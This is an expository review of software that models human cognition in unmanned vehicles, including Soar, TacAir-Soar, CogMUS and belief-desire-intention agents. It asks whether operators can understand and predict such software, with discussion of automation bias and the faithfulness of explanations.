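# Software that models human thinking in unmanned vehicles, and how well operators can understand it

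## What it means for a vehicle's software to model human thinking

Some unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles run software with parts that a psychologist would recognise: a memory, a store of beliefs, goals, plans, and rules for choosing among them. Such software can be called a cognitive algorithm, meaning that its parts or steps follow those of human thinking. Designers build it for two reasons. The first is that a vehicle that can interpret its own situation needs less steering. The second, often argued, is that operators will find the vehicle easier to follow because it reasons somewhat as people do. This second reason assumes both that the software resembles human thinking and that people can therefore understand it, and each claim needs its own evidence.

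In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) simulate a search for a missing person on their search system, DroneResponse. Several small drones fly a pattern over open ground while one operator watches a map and the video feeds. One drone leaves its route to follow something, and a label beside its icon reports that it has detected a person and is now tracking. In one version of the simulation, the object is a ball. The operator can let the drone continue, which leaves ground unsearched if the detection is wrong, or suspend the behaviour and risk losing the person it may have found.

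To choose well, the operator needs a mental model of the drone, meaning an understanding of its behavior good enough to predict what it will do next and when it is likely to be wrong.

### Supervising instead of steering

A pilot flying manually sees the aircraft drift, moves the stick and sees the result. Under supervisory control, a person plans a course of action, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome for the next plan. This account comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, and Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) adopt it in their US Army review, *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*. Civil aviation is also moving toward supervisory control. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, under which flight coordinators would give high-level commands through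 automated systems. Industry groups objected that this rules out manual control, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports. The agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

The limits of the data link are a major reason to move decisions on board. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), which introduces the work of a NATO task group, describes how these limits affect control of the vehicle. If data travel slowly relative to the vehicle's speed, manual corrections arrive too late, so the fast control loops have to run on the vehicle. If the downlink is narrow, or the sensors cover only part of the scene, the operator has to make decisions as if looking through a keyhole. If the link drops, the operator can neither notice an unexpected event nor react to it.

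Autopilots are usually programmed to fly back to the launch point when the signal is lost or the battery is low, but sometimes this is the wrong response. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes river-rescue drones with an exception built in. If a drone has found a victim and no other drone or rescue crew is near, the software turns off the return function, and when the battery runs out the drone comes down in the water and serves as a beacon. To do this correctly, the software needs some record of whether there is a victim and who else could help, in addition to the battery level.

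An operator may also have to supervise several vehicles at once. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which one person could manage up to 16 missiles in flight before performance fell. Other studies put the limit for drones lower, and one person can supervise fewer vehicles when each needs more manual control. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a small study in which five participants each played a captain who was responsible for ten ferries from a control centre on shore and had to step in when a ferry showed an anomaly. Such a captain has probably not been watching that ferry when the alarm comes, and must work out from the screen what the software has been doing and why.

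The degree of automation determines how soon the operator must understand the software's decision. On a ten-level scale that Chen and colleagues reproduce, software at level 5 acts only if the operator approves, software at level 6 gives the operator a limited time to veto, and software at level 7 acts and then informs the operator. The search drone is at about level 7, so its operator is always judging a decision already under way. Conventional automation is also what Draper and colleagues call brittle, because programmers fix its responses early in the design and it has no response to circumstances they did not foresee. Partly for this reason, they argue for artificial cognitive units, which are on-board agents that interpret the situation, choose goals and plan actions.

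### Three meanings of "models human thinking"

Software described as "cognitive" does not necessarily model human thinking. In the strict sense, a cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processing steps that is proposed as a theory of the mind and also runs as a program. Soar and ACT-R are the best-known examples. But *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveyed 84 architectures and found that the field had no clear definition of cognition and that each project started from its own premises. Usage has loosened since. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a system that may be good engineering but is far from a theory of the mind. The system joins an ontology (a structured store of facts about the domain) to several large language models, each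 with a simple role in planning and running underwater missions.

The weakest claim a designer can make is that the vehicle's behaviour looks human. For example, a drone that leaves its search pattern because its camera has detected a person does what a human searcher would do. To support this claim, the designer only needs to compare the vehicle's choices with those of skilled people in the same situations, preferably including some for which nobody tuned the software. The comparison does not show how the software makes those choices. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang write of what a drone "believes", but their drones run a state-transition model, which is a list of states, such as searching and tracking, with conditions for moving between them, such as the person detector reaching a high enough confidence.

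A stronger claim is that the program's internal organisation models human thinking. Belief-desire-intention agents, for example, store beliefs, goals and possible plans separately, and choose a plan based on their beliefs and goals. The evidence for this claim is in the program itself, so testing it doesn't require experiments on people. The natural test is to change a stored belief and see whether the behaviour changes. If the entry "person at this spot" is deleted, a drone tracking that person should go back to searching. If it keeps tracking, the stored beliefs aren't guiding its behaviour. This organisation appeals to designers who want explanations, because they can be built from what the program stores. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) pairs such an agent with an explainer for this reason, though the design has not yet been implemented.

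Researchers disagree about whether software models cognition if it only borrows its organisation from human thinking. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that John Laird, one of Soar's creators, does not count belief-desire-intention toolkits as cognitive architectures. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun reserves the scientific use of the term for models of the mind's underlying processes, but most surveys apply the term more broadly.

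The most demanding claim is that the software's steps run as they do in people, with human timing, forgetting and mistakes. Researchers who use ACT-R often aim for this. Supporting the claim requires experiments in which people and the program do the same task. The program's response times, lapses and errors must match theirs, ideally on tasks that weren't used to set its parameters. Errors matter as much as successes because the program is meant to reproduce human thinking, while a rational program only has to be right.

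Modelling human thinking includes modelling its limits, which is an odd thing to want in a vehicle. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe one such limit, the psychological refractory period, in which people respond badly to a stimulus that comes shortly after another. A model fitted to human data must reproduce this lag. An engineer building a search drone would remove it, along with any tendency to forget which fields the drone had covered, but each such change weakens the claim that the program works as people do. The limits are worth keeping only in a program designed to anticipate a human colleague.

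Models of the operator represent the person at the console, not the vehicle's reasoning, although the two kinds of model share much of their vocabulary. Wang and Pinto survey operator models that treat workload, trust, boredom and similar conditions as hidden states, which analysts find hard to define and cannot measure directly. One of these, multiple-resource theory, divides a person's capacity into separate pools, including seeing and hearing, and predicts worse performance when tasks overload any one pool. A designer might use it to choose between a spoken alert and a written one, but that would not make the drone choose its route in a more human way. The two kinds of model are easy to confuse because a cognitive architecture can serve as either. Engineers can run it as a simulated pilot to test a cockpit, or install it in the vehicle to do the piloting.

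### How people control what they do, and what they know

In a 1983 paper on models of human performance, Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory sorted behaviour by what controls it. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle. In a drone, the counterpart is the control loop that keeps it level in gusts. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure that fits a familiar situation. In rain, for example, DroneResponse's procedure is to fly lower and slower so that the camera can still pick people out.

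People use knowledge-based behaviour when no stored rule fits. They make the goal explicit, work out a plan from a mental model of their surroundings, and test it by trial or in their heads. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes an attempt at something similar on a vehicle. When a drone looking for a lost girl finds a red hat, a chain of language-model steps rates the clue, proposes a new strategy (searching the waterways), checks it for ethical and safety concerns, and determines whether to bring in the operator. The drone's behaviour is knowledge-based, but this does not establish whether its internal steps resemble a human searcher's reasoning.

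According to Rasmussen, people can report the rules they follow but cannot describe how they exercise a skill or what information they base it on. This bears on the claim that human-like software is understandable, because software that closely copied human skill would copy something that skilled people themselves cannot explain.

Rasmussen also noticed that the same indication can be a sign, which triggers a practised response, or a symbol, which the operator uses to reason about how the system works. He quotes an operator from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure written for the accidents the designers expected. A search operator who treats "person detected" as a sign may send out the ground team, while one who treats it as a symbol may ask what the detector responds to and whether a ball could trigger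 it. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen later used the scheme to advise designers to support every level without forcing people to a higher one than the task requires.

Situation awareness is what a person knows at a given moment. The usual account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perception, understanding and projection. For example, an operator might perceive that a drone has left its route, understand that it did so because its software classified something as a person and switched to tracking, and project that the drone will follow the object and leave a strip of ground unsearched. An operator can easily manage the first level and miss the others. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing the display and asking questions. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did this with recorded missions, stopping the video after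 an explanation had appeared.

### Can the operator understand it?

Interpretability is how well a person can work out from the software why the vehicle acts as it does and what it will do next. Transparency is how much the interface shows of the vehicle's state, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. A drone that runs on ten plain rules is highly interpretable, but the operator gains nothing from that if the screen shows only a dot on a map. An explanation is an account of a particular decision. Trust is the operator's readiness to rely on the vehicle, and it can grow without interpretability, transparency or explanations.

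Whether the operator can understand the vehicle comprises three questions: whether the operator can read the vehicle's state, whether that reading is faithful, and whether the operator acts better for having it. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) describes a language model assessing a pair of broken glasses found during a search. The model gives the plausible written rationale that the missing man wears glasses and that these lay beside a path he may have taken. To learn whether those facts produced the assessment, someone would have to change them, for example by describing a man without glasses, and see whether the assessment changed too, which can be done without an operator.

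Researchers need operators to test whether people would step in when the vehicle is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, and questionnaires are a poor way to test this. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses a questionnaire in which people rate statements such as "From the explanation, I know how the autonomous system works" from 1 to 5. These ratings measure only how well people feel they understand the system.

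In the drone study, readable and faithful explanations did not lead to good judgement. Of the crowd workers who watched a false detection, 87.5% could tell what the drone was doing. The explanation was also faithful, in that the interface always gave the software's own reading of the scene, which the researchers had scripted. Yet five of the seven participants with drone experience wrongly accepted that a person was there. These crowd workers correctly answered an average of 23% of the questions about the mission, compared with 62.5% in a scenario where the drone rightly reported mist.

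Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and ignore evidence against it, but their data do not fully support this. Every scenario included some kind of explanation, so there was no baseline without one, and the two scenarios involved different events. Ten crowd workers also complained that objects in the false-detection video were hard to recognise, so some of them may have accepted the label because they could not see well enough to dispute it. Participants watched recordings of about 90 seconds and then answered questions, so the study tested judgement but not intervention. Still, about half the participants made a similar error in a simulator experiment by Manzey and colleagues, reviewed by Chen and colleagues, when they followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated fault-finding aid.

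Designers should want operators to have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the vehicle is in each situation. An operator with calibrated trust might accept a detection on an empty hillside in good light but double-check one beside a football pitch. To do this, the operator needs some knowledge of how the detector fails, which a label reading "person detected" does not provide.

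## Rule-based pilots and the Soar decision cycle

Soar is a cognitive architecture that researchers have developed since the early 1980s. Programs built on it have flown simulated fighter aircraft, driven small robots and, more recently, controlled teams of simulated drones. They store their knowledge of how to act as production rules, which are if-then rules that take effect when their conditions match working memory. Working memory holds the software's current description of its situation and goals. A person can read both the rules and the memory, so Soar looks like a good basis for a vehicle that its operator can understand, though how good depends on how the rules combine to produce a decision.

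### One decision, step by step

Many rule-based programs pick one matching rule at a time and carry it out. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that Soar divides the knowledge about each action among several rules. Some rules propose a candidate action, some compare the proposals, and others carry out whichever action Soar selects. (Soar's manuals call candidate actions "operators", a term that has nothing to do with the person supervising the vehicle.)

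Suppose a drone is searching for a missing person. It has 900 metres left on one leg of its search pattern when its detector reports a person 60 metres to the side.

The cycle starts with input, when new sensor data enter working memory. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes each entry as an identifier, an attribute and a value. The drone's working memory might now hold "object 1, type, person" and "object 1, status, unverified". Soar sets no limit on the number of entries, which suits a vehicle but is unlike human working memory.

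Next, all the rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. Some only draw conclusions. For example, one might mark any object within 100 metres as close enough for a detour, so that other rules can test for the mark without repeating the calculation. One proposal rule then suggests inspecting the object because it is close and unverified, while another suggests continuing the leg because there is ground left to cover. If the camera had picked up three objects, the inspection rule would have fired three times and produced three proposals.

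These conclusions and proposals last only as long as the facts that support them. If the detector loses the object, Soar withdraws the "close enough" mark and, with it, the proposal to inspect. Soar keeps firing rules and withdrawing their results in waves until nothing changes, and then it selects an action.

Soar selects a candidate by applying a fixed procedure to the preferences that the comparison rules produce. A preference can rank one candidate above another, treat two as equal, mark one as the best or worst possible, or reject one. It can also be a number that estimates future reward, which Soar adjusts with experience. Soar uses these numbers only when the other preferences leave the choice open, so a designer can write a firm rule against flying into trees and leave finer choices to learning. If the search drone had a rule ranking inspecting above continuing whenever the battery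 was well charged, Soar would select inspection at this point.

In the application step, the rules for the selected action change working memory, and these changes remain after the rules' conditions stop matching. One such rule writes a command to fly to the object. The output step sends that command to the vehicle's controls, and the cycle returns to input.

### When the rules do not settle the choice

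Now suppose that no rule compares inspection with continuing the leg. The drone has two proposals and no basis for choosing between them, so Soar reaches an impasse. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes anything, or when Soar has selected an action but cannot complete it at once. In the last case, sometimes the action just takes time, as flying 60 metres does, and the program waits. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that Soar records the type of each impasse. A display could therefore show the operator whether the drone has too many options or none, two problems that call for different help.

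Soar responds to the impasse by creating a subgoal, or substate, which is a temporary workspace for resolving it. The same cycle runs there, with its own proposals and preferences. The drone can use its models of the two actions to look ahead. Inspecting now adds 120 metres, 60 out and 60 back. Finishing the leg first adds about 1,800 metres, because the drone must fly about 900 metres back to the object and the same distance again to resume the pattern. A rule that favours the shorter detour then creates the missing preference, Soar discards the substate, and the drone turns toward the object.

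The drone still reacts to events while it deliberates. If the object disappears from view before Soar finishes the comparison, Soar withdraws the proposal to inspect. That leaves one candidate, so the impasse ends. The substate has no direct connection to the sensors or motors. Laird explains that everything passes through the top state, where the program can monitor it.

Soar then stores what it has worked out as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the result and collects the facts from the original situation that those rules tested. These facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its action. For the search drone, the rule would be roughly "if inspecting and continuing are both proposed, the object is unverified, and the detour is shorter now than later, prefer inspecting." The next time these conditions hold, the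 drone will decide without an impasse, which in Rasmussen's terms is a shift from knowledge-based to rule-based behaviour.

Only facts that the reasoning tested can become conditions of the new rule. The drone compared distances but did not consider how often its detector is wrong on this kind of ground, so the rule would also apply where false detections are common. Laird claims that the current version of chunking produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, so any gap in that reasoning carries over into the rule. Soar doesn't use chunking when numerical preferences determined the choice, because the same reasoning might lead to a different choice another time.

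Chunking makes the drone faster, but it also leaves less of its reasoning to display to an operator. The first time, the software's record contains a comparison of two imagined flights. After that, it shows only that a rule fired, and no person wrote that rule.

### Fighter pilots in simulation

TacAir-Soar is the most ambitious pilot built on Soar. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions and accept new orders in flight. In the Synthetic Theater of War, a continuous 48-hour training exercise in 1997, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft, which were simulated. The program received symbols and numbers from a simulator and sent commands back, and it never controlled a real aeroplane.

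Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, aimed for behaviour that "looks like it is being generated by an expert-level human". They tested the program in various combat situations while military experts watched how the aircraft manoeuvred, used weapons and communicated. The experts, who could not see the program's step-by-step reasoning, judged its behaviour correct if it fitted a plausible plan that a human expert might carry out.

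The program combined a hierarchy of goals with rules that reacted to events. In an example from Jones and Laird, the pilot intends to destroy a target by firing a short-range Sidewinder missile. When the target turns, one rule calculates a new attack heading, another detects that the target is now out of the Sidewinder's range, and another proposes a longer-range Sparrow missile instead. A slight turn could have left the plan unchanged, while a larger one might have changed the higher goals too.

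Jones and Laird accept that expert-looking behaviour is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it, but they argue that the task supplies the missing evidence. They made the simulated world, instruments and controls as realistic as they could. To fly like an expert under those conditions, a program must turn roughly the same information a pilot perceives into roughly the same actions, under the same time pressure and with the same military goals. They conclude that these demands forced the design toward an accurate model of how pilots reason.

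The developers also report that making the program efficient enough to run more than 200 aircraft at once made it more human, though they had expected it to become less so. The program slowed down as more aircraft came into view because it computed the full geometry of every one. The developers had it sort contacts into low, medium and high attention and compute only what each level required, which is closer to what people do. In another case, they spent several days designing a way to take bomb-aiming calculations off the simulated pilot, then learned from military experts that real combat aircraft already had an instrument for this.

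Jones and Laird claim more than their argument supports. Realistic inputs, outputs and deadlines rule out many designs, but two programs can still turn the same radar picture into the same manoeuvre, equally fast, by different steps. To show that the task requires one set of steps, Jones and Laird would have to show that other designs fail or that TacAir-Soar's delays and mistakes match those of pilots, and they report neither. The shared need for attention doesn't show it either, because any system with limited capacity benefits from ignoring distant aircraft, and Jones and Laird themselves say that the human mechanism probably differs significantly from theirs. The bomb-aiming episode is good evidence that the same calculation burdens both pilots and software, which is useful to cockpit designers.

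Some of the resemblance also came from the source material. The developers drew on military experts and documents that already described tactics as hierarchies of goals, so the program unsurprisingly has one. Jones and Laird deliberately left out the skills that, in Rasmussen's account, people cannot describe. They assumed that expert pilots read radar symbols and move the controls by well-rehearsed routine, and let other software handle both. The program is therefore a plausible model of the part of a pilot's reasoning that pilots can put into words.

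The tests suggest that people who know the doctrine can make sense of such a program from its behaviour, since the experts could relate its manoeuvres to tactics. But Jones and Laird don't report asking the experts to predict the program's next move or pick out its mistakes, which a supervising operator would have to do.

### Robots and drone teams

TacAir-Soar's simulator supplied altitude as a number and each radar contact as a symbol with its range and heading. A physical vehicle has to extract such facts from its own sensor data. Lyle Long, Scott Hanford and their colleagues worked on this problem with their Cognitive Robotic System, which connects Soar to ordinary robot sensors and motors. In *Control of mobile robots using the soar cognitive architecture* (2009), a ground vehicle drives to a GPS position while avoiding obstacles. In *Cognitive robotics using vision and mapping systems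 with Soar*, Long, Hanford and Janrathitikarn report that the group ran the system on a six-legged robot and a wheeled one, and that a robot found its way past a cul-de-sac. A robot that always steers toward its goal would get stuck there, because getting out requires driving away from the goal for a while.

Soar had little to reason about on these drives. Hanford and Long (2010) acknowledge in *Integration of Maps into the Cognitive Robotic System* that it received only fairly basic information about its surroundings. In *Development of a Mobile Robot System Based on the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Hanford and Long (2014) describe an indoor search mission in which they gave Soar more information. As the robot moves through a building, its perception software detects intersections, and Soar uses them to build a topological map, which shows which places connect to which. Soar uses the map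 to decide where to search. After finding the object, it plans an efficient route back and generates step-by-step directions from the starting point, with the intersections as landmarks.

People also give directions by landmarks, so the robot's directions might well be easy to follow. According to the paper's summary, the robot carried out the search, which shows that Soar can run a physical search. The summary mentions no test in which a person used the directions or supervised the robot, so it is unclear whether an operator would understand a search in progress.

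*CogMUS* (2025) notes that earlier drone researchers used cognitive architectures to model pilots' decisions and to make single aircraft more autonomous, but seldom to run a team. In the CogMUS framework, every drone runs its own copy of Soar and exchanges messages with the others. The drones match a broad command, such as monitoring an area, to one or more of five mission templates, and rules break the command down into tasks for individual drones. If a drone on patrol detects something unusual, one rule proposes that it investigate and notify its teammates. If its flight path crosses a higher-priority teammate's, another rule proposes that it climb 500 feet.

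The developers tested the framework in simulation with teams of 3 to 15 drones, repeating the evaluation 30 times with targets and obstacles in different places. On average, the teams completed 84.6% of their missions, compared with 75.2% for a system with fixed rules and 71.1% for one trained by reinforcement learning. In a separate test on a defence mission, the developers removed the rules for avoiding crossing paths. The average number of near misses per mission rose from 1.2 to 27.8, and the completion rate fell from 89.3% to 78.5%.

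The test with the missing rules shows that those rules matter, but not that Soar does, since a simpler rule engine could have run them. The comparison with the fixed-rule system does not isolate Soar's effect either, because the two systems differed in their rules as well as in the engine that ran them. The paper also leaves unclear what the drones learned. It plots accuracy in understanding missions rising over about 250 rounds of training and levelling off near 82.5%, yet experts wrote the rules by hand, and the paper lists learning rules from experience as future work.

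*CogMUS* twice describes Soar's reasoning as interpretable and suggests that this could build trust. No operator took part in the experiments, so the claim is based only on the form of the rules. Plans for future work include letting human commanders guide the drones during a mission.

### Where hand-written rules run out

The climbing rule in CogMUS shows how easily a rule can miss a case. It applies to a drone whose priority is lower than its teammate's, and priorities typically run from 1 to 10. In a team of 15, at least two drones must then share a priority. If their paths cross, neither has the lower priority, so the rule doesn't apply. Another rule may cover this case, but only if an expert thought of it. TacAir-Soar's developers had the same problem in a 1994 exercise, when missile batteries they had not known about shot down some of their simulated aircraft.

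When Soar's rules leave a gap, it reaches an impasse and creates a substate to resolve it, but the substate needs rules too. If no rules help, the substate reaches its own impasse and creates another substate. *NL2GenSym* (2025) observes that this can in theory continue indefinitely. Meanwhile, the drone is still flying. Laird notes that a program can track how long it is taking and settle for a poor or even random choice.

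Wrong information is more dangerous than missing information because it causes no impasse. If the detector labels a ball as a person, the rules for a detected person match and the drone follows the ball. Nothing in the decision cycle marks the detection as doubtful. A designer could add a rule that lowers the priority of detections near sports grounds, but would first have to know that the detector fails there.

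TacAir-Soar also had trouble with people who departed from its rules. It handled radio messages with a large set of templates, similar to the brevity codes that military pilots learn. The templates worked between simulated pilots, but Jones and Laird write that they broke down with humans, who never keep to the codes in real combat. An operator supervising such a pilot by radio would have to learn its phrases and keep to them under stress.

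Language models may reduce the work of writing rules. *NL2GenSym* uses them to generate Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system, not a vehicle, in which Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The same method in a drone could fill gaps that no expert foresaw. But bad answers would become permanent too, and the new rules would not record what led the language model to its answers.

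More rules also make the program harder to read. By 1997 TacAir-Soar had over 4,500 of them, for more than 400 candidate actions. Reading them at one minute each would take 75 hours and still not show how they interact. Any rule can change an entry in working memory that another rule tests, and 4,500 rules form about ten million pairs. Formal verification can check a rule set for particular faults, but it doesn't give the operator a mental model of the vehicle.

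Explaining a decision that Soar has already made is easier than predicting its next one, and depends less on the size of the rule set. Only a small share of the rules will have fired, and programs such as Debrief and VISTA use the software's internal state to produce explanations and displays. Even if Soar thinks as people do, as those who call it easy to predict say, an operator predicting what the drone will do at the next clue has to work out which of several thousand rules will match a situation that has not yet occurred.

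## Vehicles that reason from beliefs, goals and plans

Soar determines how rules combine into a decision, but programmers choose what the rules are about. A belief-desire-intention agent has more structure built in. It has beliefs, desires (the goals it could pursue) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). The agent normally keeps an intention until it has carried it out or has a reason to drop it, so it does not have to constantly reconsider everything.

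A research group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, has built similar software for drones and tested it with military pilots. Each drone carries its own artificial cognitive unit (ACU), which copies only the aspects of human thinking that serve rational, goal-directed behaviour. *Human-UAV Co-operation Based on Artificial Cognition* (Meitinger and Schulte, 2009) describes a typical mission, in which a piloted aircraft attacks a ground target while the drones suppress the missile sites that defend it. Some of the sites are known in advance and others appear during the flight.

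### From sensor data to instructions

The group calls the ACU's reasoning the cognitive process. Suppose a drone comes within range of a missile site. Interpretation turns the sensor data into the belief that the site threatens the drone. This belief activates the goal of avoiding threats. Planning then selects an action, flying away from the site, and scheduling sends instructions to the autopilot. At each step, the ACU uses knowledge that developers wrote before the flight to process information that arises during it.

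| Step | Fixed at design time | Produced in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Environment models, which define concepts such as actor, task and resource | Beliefs about the present situation |
| Goal determination | Desires, meaning every goal the ACU could pursue, with the conditions that activate each one | Active goals |
| Planning | Action alternatives | A plan |
| Scheduling | Instruction models, such as the format of messages | Instructions to the aircraft and messages to the team |

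An ACU can respond to a situation nobody foresaw, but only with the concepts, goals and actions its developers gave it. For example, a fuel shortage will not activate a desire to save fuel unless developers wrote that desire into the ACU.

A software framework called COSA runs the four steps, and developers add the knowledge for each application. Its first version used Soar to match and apply the rules. *A Generic Cognitive System Architecture Applied to the UAV Flight Guidance Domain* (Brüggenwirth, Strenzke and colleagues, 2010) gives a sample rule that creates a belief of the type "danger" and sets its threat level to high if another aircraft is close to the ACU's own.

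An operator could read that belief without training, but checking it is harder. Brüggenwirth and colleagues want an ACU's high-level beliefs to resemble a person's situation awareness, and they recommend hiding the lower-level information behind those beliefs from the operator. This simplifies the display, but an operator who sees only "danger, high" cannot tell whether the ACU has misjudged the other aircraft's position.

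In the design that Brüggenwirth and colleagues describe, an ACU acts on stored procedures as well as on its goals. The procedures come from manuals, regulations and pilots' experience. When the situation exactly matches one of them, the ACU suspends its reasoning about goals and carries out the procedure at once. Afterwards it detects that events have departed from its plan, and it plans again. Pilots rely on routines in the same way, to keep their attention free for the mission. But a procedure can match exactly and still be wrong in unusual circumstances, so the group wanted to add a supervising function that could interrupt a procedure when it conflicted with a goal.

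### One drone offers to take another's task

Meitinger and Schulte work through an example with two ACUs, here called A and B. B has committed to destroying two targets, and A has no tasks. A's working memory contains both actors, both tasks and two commitments that name B as responsible. A uses its environment models to infer from these entries that its own workload is low and B's is high.

One of A's desires is to balance the workload in the team. This desire becomes an active goal whenever one actor's workload is low while another's is high, as is the case here. A can pursue the goal by offering to take over either target, but it needs further knowledge to choose between them. Meitinger and Schulte assume that it chooses the first target.

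A then sends B a proposal in a standard message format for software agents. Once the two have agreed, B drops its commitment to the first target, A takes on that target, and the rest of the team is informed. Each ACU now has one task, so A updates its beliefs to show a medium workload for both. The condition for A's goal no longer holds, so A stops pursuing the goal.

Someone who wanted to know why A made the offer could trace it back through the goal and the two workload beliefs to B's commitments. They could test that explanation by changing a belief. If B had only one task, its workload would be medium, and A would make no offer. A's choice of the first target is harder to explain, because the beliefs and the goal would have supported either choice.

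The example measures workload by the number of tasks an actor has. Meitinger and Schulte consider this reasonable for a machine but say that a human team member's workload would need a more elaborate model. A pilot whose only task is landing a damaged aircraft, for example, may have no attention to spare.

### A curved path that nobody planned

Because an ACU stores its goals separately from its actions, it can behave in ways that no developer specified. Meitinger and Schulte show a drone flying home from within range of a missile site that has shut down but could switch on again at any time. The drone has two active goals, to reach its base and to avoid the site. No single action serves both, because its route planner can find a way home but ignores potential threats, and flying away from the site does not take it home.

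The drone ends up alternating between them. In the published track, it is heading home at 6:56, flying away from the site at 7:12 and heading home again at 7:23. It turns away twice more, at 7:39 and 8:15, returning to its route each time. The resulting path curves around the site and leads to the base.

Meitinger and Schulte present the flight as an example of knowledge-based behaviour, Rasmussen's term for reasoning from goals when no stored rule fits. They accept that a specialised algorithm would have found a better path. Brüggenwirth and colleagues are more critical. They explain that when the drone comes too close to the site, avoiding it replaces flying home as the goal. They call the method greedy, meaning that it takes whatever step looks best at the moment. They warn that the drone may fly in loops because the software does not predict what will happen next.

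Such a loop could arise if the site lay directly between the drone and its base. The drone would fly toward home until it came too close to the site, turn away until it was clear, and then plan the same route again. Unless something changed, it could repeat this until it ran out of fuel.

An operator who saw only the curved path would probably infer that the drone had planned a detour, since a pilot who flew that path would have planned one. The operator might then expect the drone to find a way around any other site and to have allowed for the extra distance. Both predictions could be wrong, because the operator would have perceived the path correctly but misunderstood the reason for it.

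In this case, the drone is harder to understand because its behaviour looks human. The operator would have questioned an obvious zigzag but does not question the smooth curve. Showing the operator the ACU's stored goals would correct the mistake, because the operator would see the drone switching between two goals without a plan that covered both.

Brüggenwirth and colleagues call the ACU's planning a major weakness because it relied on a library of plans developers had fixed in advance. They outline a planner that would predict the effects of each possible action, interpret the predicted situation and check it against the active goals. In their example, two drones scout a route ahead of a transport helicopter and an attack helicopter, and one of the drones must later serve as a radio relay. An unknown vehicle then appears, and the attack helicopter's commander orders the drones to identify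 and mark it. The software has to work out which drone can do this and whether a drone will still be free to act as the relay in time. If it considered only the present, it would not discover a conflict until the relay was missing. If no drone will be free in time, the helicopters may have to slow down.

### The cost of matching rules

The Soar-based version of COSA was also slow, spending more than 90% of its run time matching rules against working memory. The group had used it successfully in simulation but judged it too slow for the small computers on real drones, especially as the ACUs' knowledge grew.

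The group therefore replaced Soar with its own matching program, which stores the situation as a graph of objects and the links between them. COSA's rules refer to types of object, and a type can inherit properties from a more general one. The new program has built-in support for this, which Soar lacked. In a test with several drones, the new version handled more than 200 missile sites, while the old one reached its memory limit at 50. Matching was also about ten times faster. If matching had previously taken 90% of the running time and everything else took as long as before, the whole program would have run about five times faster.

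The comparison shows that describing the situation in detail takes more computation, but it covers only one application and does not show that Soar is unsuitable for drones in general. An ACU that represents every threat as an object with its own properties and relations can report more to an operator, but it also has more to match in every cycle. Brüggenwirth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is sometimes less efficient than other software, and accept this because they believe that human-like modelling simplifies both development and interaction with people.

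### Belief-desire-intention agents elsewhere

Brüggenwirth and colleagues compare the goal-directed part of the ACU to a belief-desire-intention agent. Both can trace an action back to its goal. On the flight home, however, the early ACU chose a new direction each time the distance to the site changed. A belief-desire-intention agent that had adopted a detour as its intention would normally keep to it, but it would still need a planner that could find the detour, which the ACU did not have.

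Agents that rely entirely on stored beliefs and planning have not become common. *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a Munich doctoral thesis on guiding drones from a fighter cockpit, attributes this to the effort of modelling real problems and the time needed to solve them. Purely reactive agents are fast but cannot pursue goals beyond the procedures programmers have written for them. Many designs therefore combine the two, with one part that sets goals and makes plans and another that carries out the plans and reacts to events. The ACU's stored procedures give it a similar division.

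Another group tested cooperating software agents in flight in spring 2007, according to *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents for Coordination* (Gangl, Lettl and Schulte, 2013). The pilot of a fighter gave tasks to one real and three simulated drones, which organised the work among themselves. Gangl and colleagues describe the software as a multi-agent system, a term that covers belief-desire-intention agents but also many other designs. The flights show that a pilot in the air can hand tasks to such a team, but they do not establish whether beliefs, desires and intentions would help the pilot understand the team.

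### Five aircrew with one drone or three

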